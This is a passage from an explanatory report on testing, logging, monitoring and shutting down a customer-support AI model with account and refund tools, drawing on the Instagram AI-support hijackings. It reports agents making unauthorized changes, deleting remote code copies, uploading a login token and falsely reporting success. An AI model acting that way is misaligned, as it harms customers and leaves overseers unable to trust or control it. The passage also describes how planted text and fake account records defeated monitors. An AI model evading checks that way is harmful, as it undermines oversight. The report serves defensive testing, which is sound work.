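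Some assumptions common in agent research would have hidden both failures. Goel assumes that the underlying systems work as designed. Deng and colleagues assume that attackers can't get past the host's cryptographic authentication, and they exclude social engineering outside the agent's own channels. These are sensible ways to isolate what is new about language models. But the comparison that failed at Instagram was ordinary code in an underlying system, and a shop that copied Goel's assumption would have left it out of the table.

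## Testing, monitoring and shutting down a live assistant

The lamp shop has to test every check in its threat model before launch. After launch, it has to notice failures and be able to switch off a tool quickly.

### Scoring what changed

An assistant's reply is poor evidence of what it did, so a test has to examine the database and the outgoing messages too. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for agents, two models scored higher when they only described their changes in text than when they had to make them with working tools.

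A test that checks only for the requested change will miss any others the agent made. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. Ordinary code extracted every successful change from the record of tool calls and compared it with the list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer about an outage, so an added comment on the linked internal ticket counts as an unauthorized change.

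Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorized change. This overstates the problem, because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Runs could not fail the goal in those tasks, and any change the agent made before asking a question counted as unauthorized. In the 156 clear tasks, the figure was 4.1%. Models differed widely. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of all its runs, compared with 23.9% for DeepSeek V3.2.

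For Maya's broken lamp, the permitted effects are one $38 refund on order 4417 and one confirmation to her address on file. The test fails if anything else changes or is sent. *ClawsBench* (2026) makes this kind of check by comparing a simulated workplace's database before and after each run, including who received each email.

The shop should also check the sequence of changes. If an assistant switches an address, sends a reset link and then restores the old address, the account looks the same before and after, but a stranger may have the link. Disclosures change nothing in the database, so to catch them, testers can put a unique, made-up phone number in each test order and search replies and outgoing messages for it. A search that finds nothing is only partial evidence, because a model can leak a secret in a form that an exact search does not match, as Alpay and Alpay point out.

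### Two accounts and no model

The basic security test uses two accounts that the shop itself owns, A and B. Each has an order, confirmed email addresses and an inbox that the testers can read. The refund tool connects to the payment company's test system so that no real money moves. For each privileged tool, a tester does the following:

1. Save a copy of both accounts, log in as A, and ask the assistant for a permitted action on A's own account. This must succeed, because a tool that does nothing would pass every later step.
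2. Ask for the same action on B in several wordings, including a false claim to be B.
3. Remove the model and call the tool's function directly, using A's session and B's order or account number.
4. Repeat the direct call without a login and with an expired session, then send the same requests straight to the service behind the tool.
5. Compare both accounts with the saved copies, and read every outgoing message and payment request.

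| Tool | Attempt while logged in as A | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| get_order | Read B's order | B's made-up phone number appears in any result |
| issue_refund | Refund B's order, then refund A's own order twice | B's order shows a refund, or A receives two |
| change_email | Switch B's address, then switch A's to one that A never confirmed | Either address changes |
| send_reset_link, or the login page that replaces it | Request a link for B, sent to A's inbox | A link arrives in A's inbox |

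The direct call matters because a model's refusal can hide a missing check. If the model declines to show B's order, the chat test passes even if `get_order` would have returned it, and a more persuasive customer may get it later. Calling the function directly shows what would happen if an attacker completely controlled the model.

A test like this would probably have found the Instagram flaw without anyone tricking a model, since Meta says the bug was in a separate code path. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta's claim in March that it was rigorously testing its AI support systems to "protect against bias and ensure consistency and accuracy". Those goals concern the quality of the systems' answers, so it is unclear from the claim whether Meta also tested who could reset whose password.

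Testers run the whole assistant to see whether planted text leads the model to misuse A's own permissions, which direct calls can't show. They put a hostile gift message on A's order for the first run, then repeat the run with a harmless message for comparison.

### What zero failures proves

Passing a test means different things for code and for a model. Code that compares two customer numbers gives the same answer every time, so repeating one test 300 times adds almost nothing. A pass shows that this version of the code blocked this kind of call by this route. The shop therefore needs a test for every route and must rerun them all whenever it changes a tool or a credential.

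A model's behavior varies, so the number of tests matters. Suppose testers make 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has a probability p of success, the probability of that clean result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no attack succeeds during testing, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, or 1% for 300 tests. At that rate, 1,000 hostile attempts would produce about 10 successes on average. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish that.

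| Independent tests, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Average successes in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Tests are often not fully independent of each other, so a large number of them can be weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, in an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. If all 720 attacks were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But the evaluators ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the evaluation amounts to only 72 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 4%.

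The bound also covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it reported on, so nobody had adapted them to the models that resisted. Unlike a fixed test set, a real attacker can adapt to the target model.

In another of Anthropic's evaluations, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The shop can keep its fixed tests to detect old flaws that return, and pay somebody to try new attacks on the assistant before each major change.

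### What to log

After launch, the shop needs records that let it reconstruct what happened. Jin and colleagues list the lack of them as a threat in its own right. A record of Maya's refund would contain five things:

| Record | Example | What staff can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identity | Customer 2093, from the login session | Who made the request |
| Text before the call | Maya's messages, the order record and the system prompt | What could have influenced the model |
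| Arguments | issue_refund, order 4417, $38 | What the model proposed |
| Authorization decision | Allowed, because the order belongs to 2093 and the amount is under $50 | Which checks ran |
| Outcome | The payment company's confirmation, with the refunded total before and after | What changed and how to reverse it |

The orchestrator and the services behind the tools must write these records, because the model's account may be false. The records should include refused calls, since a series of refusals may mean somebody is probing. They must leave out credentials and working reset links, or anyone who can read the log can take over accounts. The text before the call contains private messages, so the shop should limit who can read it and delete it sooner than the rest. If staff use a language model to summarize the logs, an instruction planted in that text can reach the second model.

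Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, propose a longer list of 12 fields, whose additions include the source of the data, an identifier for any approval, and the state of the object before and after the action. They examined three collections of recorded agent runs and found no real timestamps and almost no approvals. Without timestamps and approvals, software can't check a rule such as "the customer approved this within the last day".

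### Signals of an attack in progress

Some events should never happen, so a single one justifies an alarm. Others are normal in small numbers, and the shop has to choose a threshold. These are reasonable starting points:

| Signal | Threshold | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A reset link goes to an address not on file | One | None, if the shop's rules forbid it |
| A call changes an account other than the one in the session | One | None |
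| Many accounts switch to newly added addresses | Several times the usual hourly number | An email provider is closing |
| One new address or device appears on several accounts | Three accounts | A family shares it |
| One session produces refusals for other people's orders | Five refusals | A customer is mistyping |
| Owners report changes they did not request | Two in a day | They forgot |

Instagram's attackers had about six weeks before Meta discovered them. Meta's letter does not describe the alarms it had, so we can only infer which signal would have shortened that time. The best candidate is a reset link sent to an address not on file, because Meta says that is what went wrong. An alarm on outgoing mail could have gone off at the first such link, provided it checked the address against the one on file itself and did not rely on the faulty check.

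The other signals look weaker. An average of 460 takeovers a day could easily go unnoticed among ordinary password resets on a service as large as Instagram. Complaints from owners might have helped, but some victims said they could not reach a human. If the report of Telegram discussions in March is right, outside warnings may have existed before the first date in the filing, but somebody would have had to pick out the working method from the other claims there.

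### Monitoring individual tool calls

A monitor can also check each call or conversation for signs of an attack, and the main difficulty is false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues checked recorded agent runs with software that flags risky actions, such as payments, that were not approved first. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the software flagged every action of a risky type. If the lamp shop had 1,000 harmless chats a day, a 29.3% rate would produce 293 false alarms.

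More context helped in the banking runs. Flagging only payments to recipients who did not appear in earlier account records reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker who could plant one line that looked like an account record defeated this check in 94% of the runs it had flagged. That gap closed, with no further loss of detection, when the check treated recipients as known only if they were returned by a lookup the agent itself had requested. These runs come from an old model, and the researchers only replayed them, so the results do not show how a live agent or attacker would react.

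Classifiers built on language models can raise far fewer false alarms. In Anthropic's own test on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the auto-mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%. A slower second stage cleared most of those calls but also let more dangerous actions through. If each of the lamp shop's 1,000 daily chats involved three tool calls, a 0.4% rate would mean 12 false alarms a day, though tool calls in customer support may not resemble those in coding.

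BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports far worse figures from a later stress test of auto mode. Auto mode failed to block 81% of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission, and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the 111 others. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows file edits inside a project without consulting the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the excessive actions that the classifier was supposed to review. A language model judged the actions, with human verification. The summary is weak evidence, but it gives reason not to assume that the vendor's rates hold for differently chosen tasks.

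A classifier trained on the wrong kind of data can also cause most of the false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) tested a system for checking agents' actions by giving it 50 legitimate actions. At its strictest setting, the system blocked 18 of them, 14 because of errors by a classifier trained on injected text rather than tool calls. The default setting, which bypassed that classifier for the kinds of action it often misjudged, blocked none. By the formula above, zero in 50 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

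Monitors for ordinary failures can also raise many false alarms. In *AgentForesight* (2026), general-purpose models that watched groups of agents for mistakes raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of the sound runs. A small model trained for the job raised them on 2.4%, though it identified the faulty step in only about 60% of the failed runs.

A high share of false alarms may be acceptable when a monitor only sends cases to staff. *ADR* (2026) reports on a monitoring system in use at a company, where analysts judged 49% of alerts false, 17% real but harmless (mostly from the company's own security testers), and 34% real problems, most often exposed credentials. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a simple detector based on word frequencies flagged a tenth of conversations with simulated support agents and found 72% of the cases where the agent falsely reported success. Half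 of its flags were wrong. The best language-model judge found 13% of the cases at the same flag rate. It is worth an employee's time to read two flagged chats to find one customer who never got her refund, but a monitor with that error rate probably shouldn't block refunds automatically, because half of those it blocked would be legitimate.

### Shutting down one tool

Suppose the lamp shop's alarm for reset links goes off on a Sunday. The person on call should be able to do the following without waiting for a developer:

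1. Disable the tool in the orchestrator and in the service behind it, so that direct calls fail too. The chat stays open for other questions and tells customers that this function is unavailable.
2. Revoke the tool's credential, cancel outstanding links and log everyone out of the affected accounts. A thief who is already logged in no longer needs the link.
3. Preserve the logs and list every account that the tool changed since the flaw appeared, including changes from before the alarm.
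4. Restore the old email addresses from the log, and require owners to prove their identity before they log in.
5. Give owners a way to reach an employee who has the authority to return an account.
6. Notify them at their old addresses and registered phones, because a thief may be reading the current address.

To be able to disable one tool without affecting the rest, the shop has to give each tool a separate credential beforehand. In its original design, change_email and send_reset_link share one login to the account service, so revoking that login would disable both. Customers would also lose the website's account page if it uses the same login. A rehearsal on the test accounts will show how long the steps take and what else breaks.

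Software can trigger the first step automatically after an event that should never happen. For the other signals, staff should decide whether to shut down, because an automatic shutdown would let an attacker close the tool to everyone by provoking false alarms. Automatically stopping a single conversation is less risky. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session.

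Meta disabled its tool and cancelled the links on the day the problem was discovered, but notifying the owners went less smoothly. This Week in Security, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April*, reported that Instagram first notified people with a password-reset message. An unrequested reset message can also be a sign of an attack, so a careful owner might delete it. The shop's notice should explain what happened and tell customers to open the website themselves instead of clicking a link.

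### How operators disclose incidents

The public learned of the Instagram takeovers from hackers' videos and the press, and This Week in Security reports that Meta first revealed the number of victims in its breach notice. Such notices concern personal data, so a flaw that only let customers collect false refunds might never lead to one. Meta's earlier incident with an in-house agent became public because a news site obtained internal messages, and the ServiceNow flaw became public because an outside researcher found it.

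Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed some of its own incidents. Its engineering post on auto mode mentions an internal log of cases in which agents deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. Its August post adds three actions that the classifier stopped, including one that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Both posts promote the product that blocks such actions, and neither gives dates or a total, so nobody can calculate from them how often agents cause harm or whether the rate is falling.

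Meta's letter is more useful to other operators in that it identifies the check that failed and the planned repair. But Meta does not explain how it found the flaw after six weeks, and other companies would need to know that to judge whether their own alarms would have gone off sooner.
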